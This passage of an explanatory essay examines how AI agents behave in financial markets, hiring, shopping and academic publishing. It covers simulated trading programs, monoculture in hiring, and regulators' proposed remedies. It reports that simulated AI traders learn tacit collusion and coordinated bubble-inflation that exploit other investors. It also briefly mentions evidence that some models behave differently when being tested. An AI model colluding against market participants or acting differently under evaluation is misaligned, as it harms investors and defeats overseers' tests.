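Yet the programs also earned more than competitive profits in those markets, because they shared a learning bias. Suppose cautious trading always earns 4, while aggressive trading earns either 15 or −5, for an average of 5. A program correctly estimates the value of aggressive trading at 5 and gives each new result a weight of 20%. After one loss, its estimate drops to 3, so it switches to cautious trading. It then stops learning about aggressive trading, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky result has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps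 trading aggressively until bad results bring its estimate below 4. If aggressive trading instead earned either 4 or 6, one bad result would lower the estimate only to 4.8, and the program would continue trading aggressively.

If every program makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", to distinguish it from learned punishment, which they call "artificial intelligence".

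| | Price-triggered punishment | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little random trading and prices loosely tied to value | Heavy random trading or prices closely tied to value |
| Effect of more random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of more patient programs | More collusion | Little change |
| Who mainly loses | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

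*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that profits were above the competitive level when random trading was light or heavy, but not in between. Punishment triggered by prices is more effective when there are fewer speculators. The learning bias probably depends less on their number, since it doesn't require anyone to detect cheating. In both cases, prices contain less information and the market becomes less liquid, so trades move prices more.

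Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires agreement or intent. That matters for deciding whether anyone did wrong, but investors lose money either way. Calvano and colleagues more usefully reserve "collusion" for high profits that depend on reward and punishment, and they expect firms to quickly drop programs that optimize badly. By that standard, the learning bias is a mistake rather than collusion, although it is profitable when everyone makes it.

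This kind of collusion should also be easier to break, because a trader with a better program could trade aggressively without being punished. Dou and colleagues think this is unlikely because rivals would upgrade too, and everyone's profits would fall. Their argument is unconvincing because firms in the investment dilemma also end up with lower profits, yet both still buy the better model. Firms would hold back from upgrading only if they were already colluding over which programs to use.

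### Speculators that plan ahead

The programs in that study only react to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes further work with speculators that anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Some other investors in this market follow trends. Knowledge at Wharton covered the research in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

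Suppose good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 110. The planning speculators buy together until the price passes 110, and trend-followers join in because the price is rising. The speculators then sell to them at inflated prices, and the price falls back towards 110. The same method works in reverse after bad news.

Inflating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than cautious trading. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. And if one of them breaks from the plan before a bubble has formed, the others have little way to punish it. The simulated speculators still learned to coordinate without communicating when trend-following was strong. Skilled traders gain here by pushing prices away from fundamental value, whereas competition normally pushes prices towards it.

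Goldstein argues that such simulations have few of the usual problems of laboratory experiments, because AI agents "do not know the difference" between the laboratory and the real market. But a program could behave identically in both and still get different results, since real markets have different participants, rules and ways to enter. Both studies show that these strategies are possible, but not how common they would be.

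### What gets in the way

Training time is the most obvious obstacle. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take eight years with a round every five minutes, or 14 minutes with a round every millisecond. Firms could also train their programs in simulations first, although much of what a program learns is specific to its partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, their score on the profit scale fell from 85% to about 20%. The score then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

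Differences between agents are another obstacle to collusion. Dou and colleagues gave all their simulated speculators the same algorithm and settings, which they consider helpful for collusion but not strictly necessary. Real firms might end up with similar systems if they bought them from the same supplier. But results for one kind of AI may not hold for another. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. Q-learning investors coordinated well, while LLM investors coordinated less because their beliefs differed.

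Adding competitors also weakens collusion, but doesn't end it at once. Calvano and colleagues' programs scored 64% with three firms and 56% with four. With more exploration, three firms reached about 75%. When one firm entered and left at random, the score fell below 60%, the largest effect of any market change they tried.

High profits attract real entrants, so their arrival isn't random. If two colluding traders buy 2.5 units each, a third can buy another 2.5 and earn 6.25. It would earn only 2.8 if the first two were competing. Its entry also cuts each colluder's profit from 12.5 to 6.25.

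Suppose instead that every entrant joins the collusion. If research costs each trader 1, traders keep entering until there are 25, each earning 1 from trading and so making no profit after research. The mispricing is still 5, compared with 1 under competition. So collusion can keep prices wrong, but it may not preserve anyone's profits unless something also keeps new traders out.

Learning can also get harder as agents multiply. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) simulated trading in ten US shares, using a model of investor demand based on real data. Their AI traders learned from public information through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table. The simulation hid past trades from the agents, so they could not punish each other. Gufler and colleagues compared the agents with rational traders who knew exactly how prices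 form.

The AI traders reacted in the right direction, buying more when the signals were better and making prices more accurate. But as their number grew, they fell further behind the rational traders because they increased their positions too much. They did this because each agent's random trial trades moved the price, and the others could not separate those movements from the effects of their own trades. The agents earned less than rational traders would have and left more predictable returns in the market.

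Profits can fall as more AI traders compete, even when the mispricing shrinks less than theory predicts. A backtest of a single agent would not show this. The drop may be smaller for agents that finish learning before they trade, since they no longer need to experiment.

### Where to expect erosion and where to expect collusion

Real markets offer much less evidence than simulations do. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That fits collusion, but a firm could also raise its markup by learning which customers will pay more. They also mention that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have started using generative AI for pricing, so better evidence may follow.

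There is even less evidence from financial markets. Gary Gensler, while chair of the US securities regulator, said that high-frequency trading programs were already showing cooperative behavior, according to Dou and colleagues. But Goldstein points out that no available data show which traders use which algorithms, so researchers can't yet test whether learning programs collude in real markets. By contrast, decades of actual returns show that trading strategies become less profitable after they are published.

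In large, open markets, agents using widely known strategies seem more likely to compete away their advantage than to collude. Many firms can trade a popular US share, they can't easily identify who moved its price, and a newcomer can profit from any mispricing the others leave. Collusion is more plausible where the same three or four dealers quote prices for a rarely traded bond every day, can see each other's quotes, and have little reason to fear a new competitor.

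AI could make markets more or less competitive. Cheaper research makes it easier for a newcomer to enter and undercut a colluding group. But if most newcomers rent the same agent with the same default instructions, they may avoid undercutting just as the existing firms do.

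## Do the same effects appear outside financial markets?

Trading is unusual because its agents compete over the same assets, see the same prices and can act within seconds. Hiring, shopping and academic publishing lack some of these features, but AI has spread through all three, and each offers evidence on at least one of the effects found in trading.

### Cover letters that anyone can write

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and the 2.7 million applications they received from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an LLM grade proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each one fitted the particular job.

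Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the average bid was about $149, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the last four months of the sample, the same improvement was worth a $14.85 price cut.

Employers had valued proposals as a sign of effort. The longer workers spent on an application, the higher they scored and the more likely they were to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023, the site added a tool that writes the proposal at the click of a button. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones workers spent longest on now scored lower. High scores no longer predicted good results, and although effort still did, employers couldn't see it.

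Suppose a tailored letter takes a good worker one hour to write and a poor worker four, and either would spend up to three hours to look like a good worker. Only good workers write one, so employers can trust it as a sign of a good worker. If an LLM cuts the time to six minutes for everyone, poor workers write letters too, and employers can no longer use them to tell the two groups apart. The first poor worker to use the LLM has an edge, which disappears as others start using it.

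The advantage a job applicant gains from an AI writing tool fades as other applicants adopt it, much as a trading advantage does. But employers then know less about applicants than before, whereas prices become more accurate when traders compete away a mispricing.

The timing also points to LLMs more clearly than in the study of GPT-4 and news headlines, where most of the decline came before ChatGPT's release. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored three points higher raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. The effect began to shrink after ChatGPT was released and fell to about 10% after the site added its own tool.

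To estimate the effect on who gets work, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it with proposals that give employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers rely more on price. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers were about as well off as before because lower pay made up for weaker hires.

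These changes in hiring are simulated and probably overstate what had happened by 2024, when proposals still had some influence. The model also infers ability from workers' bids and effort instead of measuring it directly.

### Two employers, one algorithm

Employers also use AI, often from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how sharing an AI can hurt employers even if it is better than their own judgment. Monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. In the paper's theoretical model, two employers each hire one person, in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, using either its own ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both.

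Suppose there are three candidates, one worth 100 to either employer and two worth nothing. An employer judging alone ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm is more accurate, ranking that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The employers' own mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the algorithm's. Each employer's expected gain is as follows.

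| | Rival uses own judgment | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses own judgment | 41.25 | 38 |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 47.5 | 40 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 40 instead of 41.25. This is the same trap as in the investment dilemma, except that here neither side spends anything.

The loss comes from the second hire. When the algorithm's first choice is wrong, a second employer that follows the same list finds the strong candidate next only half the time. If it judged the two remaining candidates for itself, it would pick the strong one 65% of the time. Unlike the losses of August 2007, this one can occur without an outside shock.

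The loss from sharing an algorithm is also small. Employers lose about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own cases, with three candidates, and about 0.2% in another, with three employers and four candidates. A much better algorithm removes the problem. If it ranked the strong candidate first 70% of the time and second 20%, each employer would get 45. The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in some cases an employer does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

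### Applicants whom everyone rejects

Monoculture can seriously harm particular applicants even when it does little harm to employers. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants, both will reject 16% of applicants if they decide independently, but 40% if they use the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this effect by dividing the share of people whom everyone rejects by the share expected from independent decisions, which gives 2.5 in the example above. In their experiments, training models on the same data reliably raised this ratio, while building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects.

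The best real-world evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes its records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so some positions shared a model, and employers typically reject anyone the model doesn't recommend. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, only about 3% would have got none at the average rejection rate of 42%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with about 0.02% if decisions were independent. These predictions are rough because some positions reject more people than others, but the paper also finds a clear excess after allowing for that.

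They suggest that the excess may be peculiar to centralized screening, citing an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce.

That comparison probably exaggerates the algorithms' role. The earlier experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in how well they suit a job, so even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak ones. The records don't show how much of the excess comes from this and how much from shared mistakes.

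When Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the company's models assess a sample of 939 applicants, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But applicants would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

Firms that use different LLMs might still reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked an LLM at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. All the firms had the same job description, though, so some agreement would be reasonable.

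### More offers, worse choices

In the n-trader example, more competition improves the price. That should help shoppers too, but only if their agents compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market at Microsoft. LLM agents shopped for customers with requirements such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, while other agents represented the businesses. The researchers measured the value of purchases minus their price, and a purchase had value only if it met every requirement.

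Showing the shopping agents 100 search results instead of 3 made their purchases worse. The customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

A likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. Suppose two of the top three search results suit the customer, but only ten of the top hundred do. An agent that contacts every business on its list and accepts the first offer would get a suitable one 67% of the time with the short list and 10% with the long one.

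If most customers used such agents, businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from better food or lower prices. High-frequency trading has similar speed races because exchanges process orders in sequence by rule, but these agents could have waited and compared offers. A better model or a simple instruction to collect several first might therefore fix the problem.

The market was also artificial. The businesses were invented, nobody learned from earlier purchases, and the models date from 2025 or before. But newer research suggests the order of offers still matters. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for booking agents, first tests whether a model just takes the first proposal, because such a model's choices can't be used to infer its preferences. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market influenced the opening offers of both buyers and sellers.

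LLMs also have trouble selling. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 11 leading models competed in auctions for customers whose preferences they didn't know. The best model earned less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight, and the models that won the most customers often didn't earn the most.

### Crowded attention

Agents can also compete for people's time. arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth sped up from about 10% a year to 40%. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

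On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. October still set a record, with about 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth at the recent pace would have produced about 41,500, so the limit had no obvious effect in its first month. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

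If readers have a fixed amount of time and spread it evenly across papers, doubling the number of papers halves the attention each one gets. But an author who posts two papers still gets twice as much attention as an author who posts one, so every author has a reason to post more, even though total attention doesn't grow.

These figures show congestion, not that the papers are worse. telescoper blames AI for a flood of "boilerplate papers", while Boboris also says that AI makes parts of research faster and easier. Twice as many papers could contain twice as many good results. To find out whether quality fell, someone would have to compare random samples of papers from before and after the increase.

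Freelancer.com has better data on attention because it records employers' clicks. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63 after ChatGPT's release, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered only about 17 of them, up from 12. An application's chance of winning fell by 55%, while employers filled almost as large a share of jobs as before.

### When is trading a good guide?

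Trading is a better guide to arenas where one agent's gain is another's loss than to those where everyone can gain. Only one freelancer can win a job, so a tool that makes all of them more persuasive helps none of them for long. But the same tool can also be used in ways that benefit everyone. Galdin and Silbert distinguish between writing to persuade and writing to inform. An LLM that helps an employer describe a job clearly can lead to better matches, no matter how many other employers use one. In a less crowded market, workers might also use LLMs to show which kinds of job suit them.

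It also matters whether using a strategy changes what it exploits. Buying a cheap share raises its price, and mass-produced tailored letters make tailoring meaningless. But a program that predicts when machines will break down stays just as accurate when every factory has it. The first factory to use it loses its lead over the others, but they all still have fewer breakdowns.

An advantage fades sooner when rivals can see what works, as traders could after academics published trading strategies. Visible results also help correct mistakes. A trader who notices that others have pushed a share's price too low can buy it and profit. An employer could similarly gain by hiring good applicants whom a shared algorithm rejects, but employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Shared mistakes may therefore last longer in hiring than in trading.

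Reaction speed matters most for sudden failures. Employers took months to give less weight to proposals, while trading programs can respond to each other within milliseconds, so a hiring market is unlikely to have anything like the Flash Crash. But an arena can speed up when people hand their decisions to agents, especially if those agents reward whoever replies first.

As in trading, agents are more likely to fail together if they rely on the same inputs, even when their models differ. The hiring platform pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against that person at several employers with separate models.

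## What would reduce the risk of many agents failing together?

If agents fail together because they are alike, one possible remedy is to vary the model they run on, the losses they tolerate before selling, or how fast they trade. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a separate study from the one of nine LLM judges, compared these options in a simulated stock market. Varying the agents' risk settings cut market-wide selling by about half, but spreading clients across more AI companies did not reduce it.

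### A simulated market of AI-advised clients

Each client in the simulation has an agent that divides the client's money between cash and shares in 20 large US companies. In the standard version, agents control 5% of the market. Prices follow real daily returns from 1990 to 2022, shuffled in blocks, and the agents' orders push them up or down. The agents are simple programs rather than LLMs, but Kohli used data on real models to decide how similar the agents' views should be.

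- One company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, so two random clients have a 66% chance of using the same provider.
- Of the variation that comes from the models, 48% is common to all providers, and the other 52% is common only to clients of the same provider. Two random clients therefore share 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66, or 82%, of it.
- The models account for 60% of the variation in agents' views, and clients' own circumstances for 40%. The correlation between two agents' views is therefore 0.6 × 0.82, or 0.49.
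- By the earlier formula, a very large group with that correlation is worth 1/0.49, or about 2.0 independent decision-makers.

Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise this only to 3.5. The 48% comes from Ross and colleagues' comparison of just seven models, so both numbers are rough.

The agents' views mainly affect which shares they prefer, and separate rules determine when they move to cash. Half of the agents have a volatility target. For a client who normally keeps 60% in shares, the target is 12%, so if the portfolio's volatility reaches 16%, the agent cuts the shares to 45%. Thirty percent of the agents halve a client's shares once the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak. All agents check these rules daily and trade immediately.

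Kohli's main measure, tail liquidation, is how much the agents push down the whole market in a very bad five-day period. Only 1% of five-day periods have a larger fall caused by the agents. Tail liquidation was 0.6% when agents controlled 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as high as with an older kind of automated adviser, which had the same views but checked each client's portfolio only once a month, on staggered dates. The size of the difference is uncertain, since the interval for this ratio is 1.0 to 2.6 at the standard 5% share.

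Tail liquidation rises slowly here because Kohli assumes that price impact grows with the square root of order size. With linear impact and risk rules for every agent, tail liquidation rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share grew from 5% to 20%. Linear impact may be more accurate for all orders combined, so the standard figures could be too low.

### Which changes reduced the selling?

Kohli then tested remedies on the same price histories and clients. The table shows how each remedy changed tail liquidation and client welfare, with 95% intervals. Client welfare is the average return minus a penalty for risk.

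| Change | Tail liquidation | Client welfare (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients spread evenly over ten providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
| Clients' own circumstances count for 80% instead of 40% | +6% ± 3 | +0.41 ± 0.13 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Participation limit | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
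| Varied risk settings | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
| The last three together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

The participation limit caps the agents' orders at 10% of a day's volume once their combined orders reach 20%. Varied risk settings give agents different volatility targets, loss thresholds and ways of measuring volatility. These settings alone achieved most of the 63% reduction that all three measures achieved together. But combining the measures meant the limit took effect on only 0.7% of days, compared with 15% when it was used alone.

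The best remedy depends on the rule that triggers the sales. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail liquidation by 65% and spreading out trades cut it by 19%. When every agent had a loss limit, spreading out trades cut it by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference. Volatility targets mostly respond to swings that all agents see at the same time, and slower trading doesn't remove those swings. Loss limits cause large sudden sales, which do less damage when agents spread them out.

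The combination cut tail liquidation by 59% to 70% in all 14 alternative versions of the market, including one with straight-line price impact. The effect on clients was less stable, ranging from a loss of about 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7, and none of the estimates was distinguishable from zero. So although Kohli reports "no measurable cost", there may still be a cost that the simulations were too noisy to detect.

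The experiment also applied each remedy to all agents at once, so it didn't show a problem that competition would create. Suppose ten funds must each sell 8 units, and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01%. If they all sell at the same pace, their average price is 0.4% below the starting price. If one sells everything before the others begin, its average price is 0.04% below the starting price and the others' is 0.44% below. Each fund would prefer to sell first while the others sell slowly, so spreading out trades is unlikely to last as a voluntary practice, even if it would benefit the group.

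Kohli also replayed seven real market declines with the agents added. In the 2020 replay, with agents controlling 10% of the market, twice the standard share, these 20 companies' shares fell 8.6 percentage points further than their actual 39.7%. With the three remedies, the extra fall was 2.5 points, but the margin of error was 2.6 points because there were only three runs. In the 2008 replay, the agents reduced the maximum fall by 1.5 percentage points because they sold early and began buying back before the bottom.

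The 2020 figure is probably too high. The replay leaves out investors who would have bought shares once the agents' selling lowered prices. The real 2020 prices also already reflect sales by funds with similar risk rules, so if agents had been managing some of that money, the replay would count the same sales twice.

### Why mixed models help in some tests but not this one

Other studies found that using different models helps, at least a little. In Begin and colleagues' study, the errors of mixed groups of models were less correlated than those of copies of one model. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a crash was shallower with three models than with DeepSeek alone. Kohli's seemingly contradictory result concerns a different kind of failure.

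Suppose a hundred agents all prefer company B to company A, and each moves $1,000 from A to B. A's shares fall, B's rise, and the market as a whole barely moves. Now suppose volatility rises and each agent moves $1,000 from shares into cash. All share prices fall. Shared opinions mostly cause trades from one company to another, which crowd agents into the same companies, while shared risk rules cause moves from shares into cash.

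Kohli's results follow this pattern. When agents acted more strongly on their opinions, the largest five-day price moves they caused in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.9%, while tail liquidation hardly changed. Making those agents' views more personal reduced the price gaps between shares by 15%.

Kohli also recommends model diversity to reduce crowding, but the evidence is weak. Ten equal providers reduced the gaps between shares by only 5% when agents acted strongly on their opinions, and by 1%, within the margin of error, when they didn't. A large effect was unlikely because ten equal providers raise the effective number of decision-makers only from 2.0 to about 3.1, which shrinks the agents' typical net order in a share by about 20%. If price impact grows with the square root of order size, that reduces the price move by about 10%.

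More personal views slightly increased market-wide selling, again because price impact grows with the square root of the order imbalance. A sale of 1 unit in a share with no other orders outstanding moves its price by √1 − √0 = 1. If agents have already sold 4 units more than they bought, the same sale moves the price by only √5 − √4, or about 0.24. When agents crowd into the same trades, many shares are already far out of balance, so a general sell-off moves them less. This advantage of crowding mostly disappeared when price impact was proportional to the imbalance, so it would be a poor reason to want less variety.

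Wang and Saxena's market had only one asset, so any shared opinion led directly to buying or selling the whole market. The LLMs also decided when to sell, so adding a model that held on after prices fell reduced the selling. In Kohli's market, agents sold according to fixed rules, which stayed the same when the model changed. Model diversity should therefore matter more if firms let LLMs set their own risk limits. For example, if most clients' agents ran on one model that tended to set a 15% loss limit, the model would cause their sales to coincide.

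Diversity also helps when one provider fails. Kohli gave some agents falsely pessimistic views for five days, as a poisoned data source might. When the error affected only one provider, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider had 80% of clients, 0.67% if it had 40%, and 0.19% if it had 10%. When all providers made the error, the market fell by about 1.2% however the clients were divided.

A provider could accidentally cause many agents to fail together. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members, drawn mostly from financial and technology firms, worried that firms have little control over changes to the models they rent, which often come at short notice. Members also noted that different models can fail at the same time, partly because the systems around them have the same weaknesses.

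### Warnings and findings from the authorities

Financial authorities have said a lot about agents acting together, mostly about what could happen. Systemic risk is the risk that many participants fail together and stop the whole system from working. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told members of the UK Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, but that herding was a potential one.

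The following April, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, similarly concluded in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that firms had not adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but that risks would probably increase, perhaps quickly. In June, she warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify price swings in a crisis. In November, Hall warned more specifically that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

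In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, the committee wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. The report's summary links this difficulty mainly to cyber and operational risks. It also describes a recent case of forced or hurried selling, in which hedge funds cutting their debt apparently helped push up French government borrowing costs. Many of these funds follow similar strategies, but the Bank does not attribute the episode to AI agents.

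The strongest official evidence is about adoption. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives figures from an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms rather than money and cover all financial services, so they don't measure how much agents trade. The committee still considered agents' role in systemically important functions limited.

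The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. Business Quarter reports that they cover subjects including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These practices can improve how one firm runs its agents, but a firm could follow them all and still not know that fifty others will sell at the same moment.

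The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study groups of agents. *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which LLMs act as portfolio managers. Researchers plan to compare LLMs with rule-based managers under the same conditions, look for what makes the LLMs' decisions more or less correlated, and test interventions. The project has not published any results yet, but it could fill a gap in Kohli's work by showing whether real LLMs mostly switch between assets or leave the market together.

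### What would other remedies target, and what would they cost?

Authorities and researchers have proposed several remedies beyond the ones that Kohli found most effective. They address different problems.

| Remedy | What it targets | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | Failure of one provider | Some firms may have to use a worse model |
| Disclosure of models used | Hidden dependence on one provider | Doesn't show when agents will sell |
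| Trading halts | Selling that outpaces buyers | Sellers may rush to trade before the halt |
| Kill switches | Faulty agents | May stop useful trades and payments too |
| Stress tests with many agents | Joint failures | Results become outdated when models change |
| Public aims in agents' objectives | The incentive to sell first | Careful firms may lose money to others |

**Disclosure.** If firms reported which models they use, a regulator could quickly find everyone affected by a faulty update. But the reports would be little help in predicting market-wide selling. Kohli tried to forecast tail liquidation in 240 simulated markets with different settings. Provider concentration explained none of the variation, and the similarity of agents' views explained 12%. An index based on the agents' combined orders, market volatility and price impact explained 56%, but its average error was still 0.39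 percentage points, when typical tail liquidation was 0.87%. All the test markets also came from Kohli's own model.

Firms would object to publishing their orders, since rivals could copy or exploit them. Kohli proposes that platforms instead combine encrypted totals and add random noise, so that a regulator sees only the sum. In the simulation with 10 million clients, a participation limit based on the noisy totals worked as well as one based on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days.

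The UK can also supervise important technology suppliers directly, through a regime for "critical third parties". As of April 2026 the government had not designated any, although Breeden's letter says preparations were advancing. This oversight could make a provider less likely to fail, but it wouldn't stop agents that are working properly from all selling at the same time.

**Trading halts** give buyers time to return, as the five-second pause did in the Flash Crash. The standard objection is that traders who expect a halt will hurry to sell before it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose trading stops for the day once the market is down 7%, and it is already down 6%. Ten agents each want to sell 20 units, and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01 percentage points. If they spread their sales over the afternoon, they lower the price by 2 points, but new buyers raise it by 1.5,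 and the market ends the day down 6.5% without a halt. If they all sell immediately because they fear being unable to sell later, the market is down 7% after only 100 of the 200 units are sold, and trading stops.

Agents that forecast the same halt would probably start selling at the same time, so the problem could be worse with AI than with people. A pause of a few seconds gives them less reason to hurry than a halt for the rest of the day. Kohli's market also has a 7% halt, but its agents anticipate neither the halt nor the participation limit. The 35% reduction from the participation limit could therefore shrink if real agents learned to trade just before it took effect.

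**Kill switches.** Breeden's speech raises the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. But members of the AI Consortium noted that agents may act too fast for the usual process of raising an alarm and deciding what to do. Some also worried that switching off a system could block payments that depend on it. An agent switched off after selling one asset but before buying another would be left with half a trade. If many of the agents were market makers, switching them all off would remove buyers when they were most needed. A switch for one firm's broken agent seems much safer than one for every agent that uses the same model.

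Stress tests that examine one agent at a time can miss the danger. In the earlier example of forced selling, a single fund with debt turned a 2% fall into 2.1%, while 25 identical funds turned it into about 10%. Each of the 25 would have passed any reasonable test on its own. A useful test has to run many agents in the same market and let them react to each other's trades over several rounds.

The Bank has run such exercises with human participants, and Breeden agrees in her letter with Parliament's Treasury Committee that stress tests are valuable for AI. But agents are harder to test than written rules. A provider can change the model the week after a test, and Breeden points to evidence that some models behave differently when they are being tested. Firms would also have to give the Bank a working copy of their agents or the instructions they run on, which may be their most valuable secret.

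**Public aims.** Breeden also suggests studying whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. An agent might be instructed to count some of the damage its sales do to others as its own loss. This would address the reason funds sell first, which halts and tests do not. But a firm that did this alone would be among those selling at 0.44% below the starting price, while a less careful rival sold at 0.04% below. Regulators would probably have to require it of every firm, then check that agents followed the aim and not just its wording.

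The instructions would also need to apply only in a crisis. An agent that always tries to avoid moving prices will trade less even when it has good information. This makes prices less accurate and, as in the n-trader example, raises the traders' combined profit. A rule meant to keep markets stable could therefore lead competing agents to limit their trading as colluding agents would.
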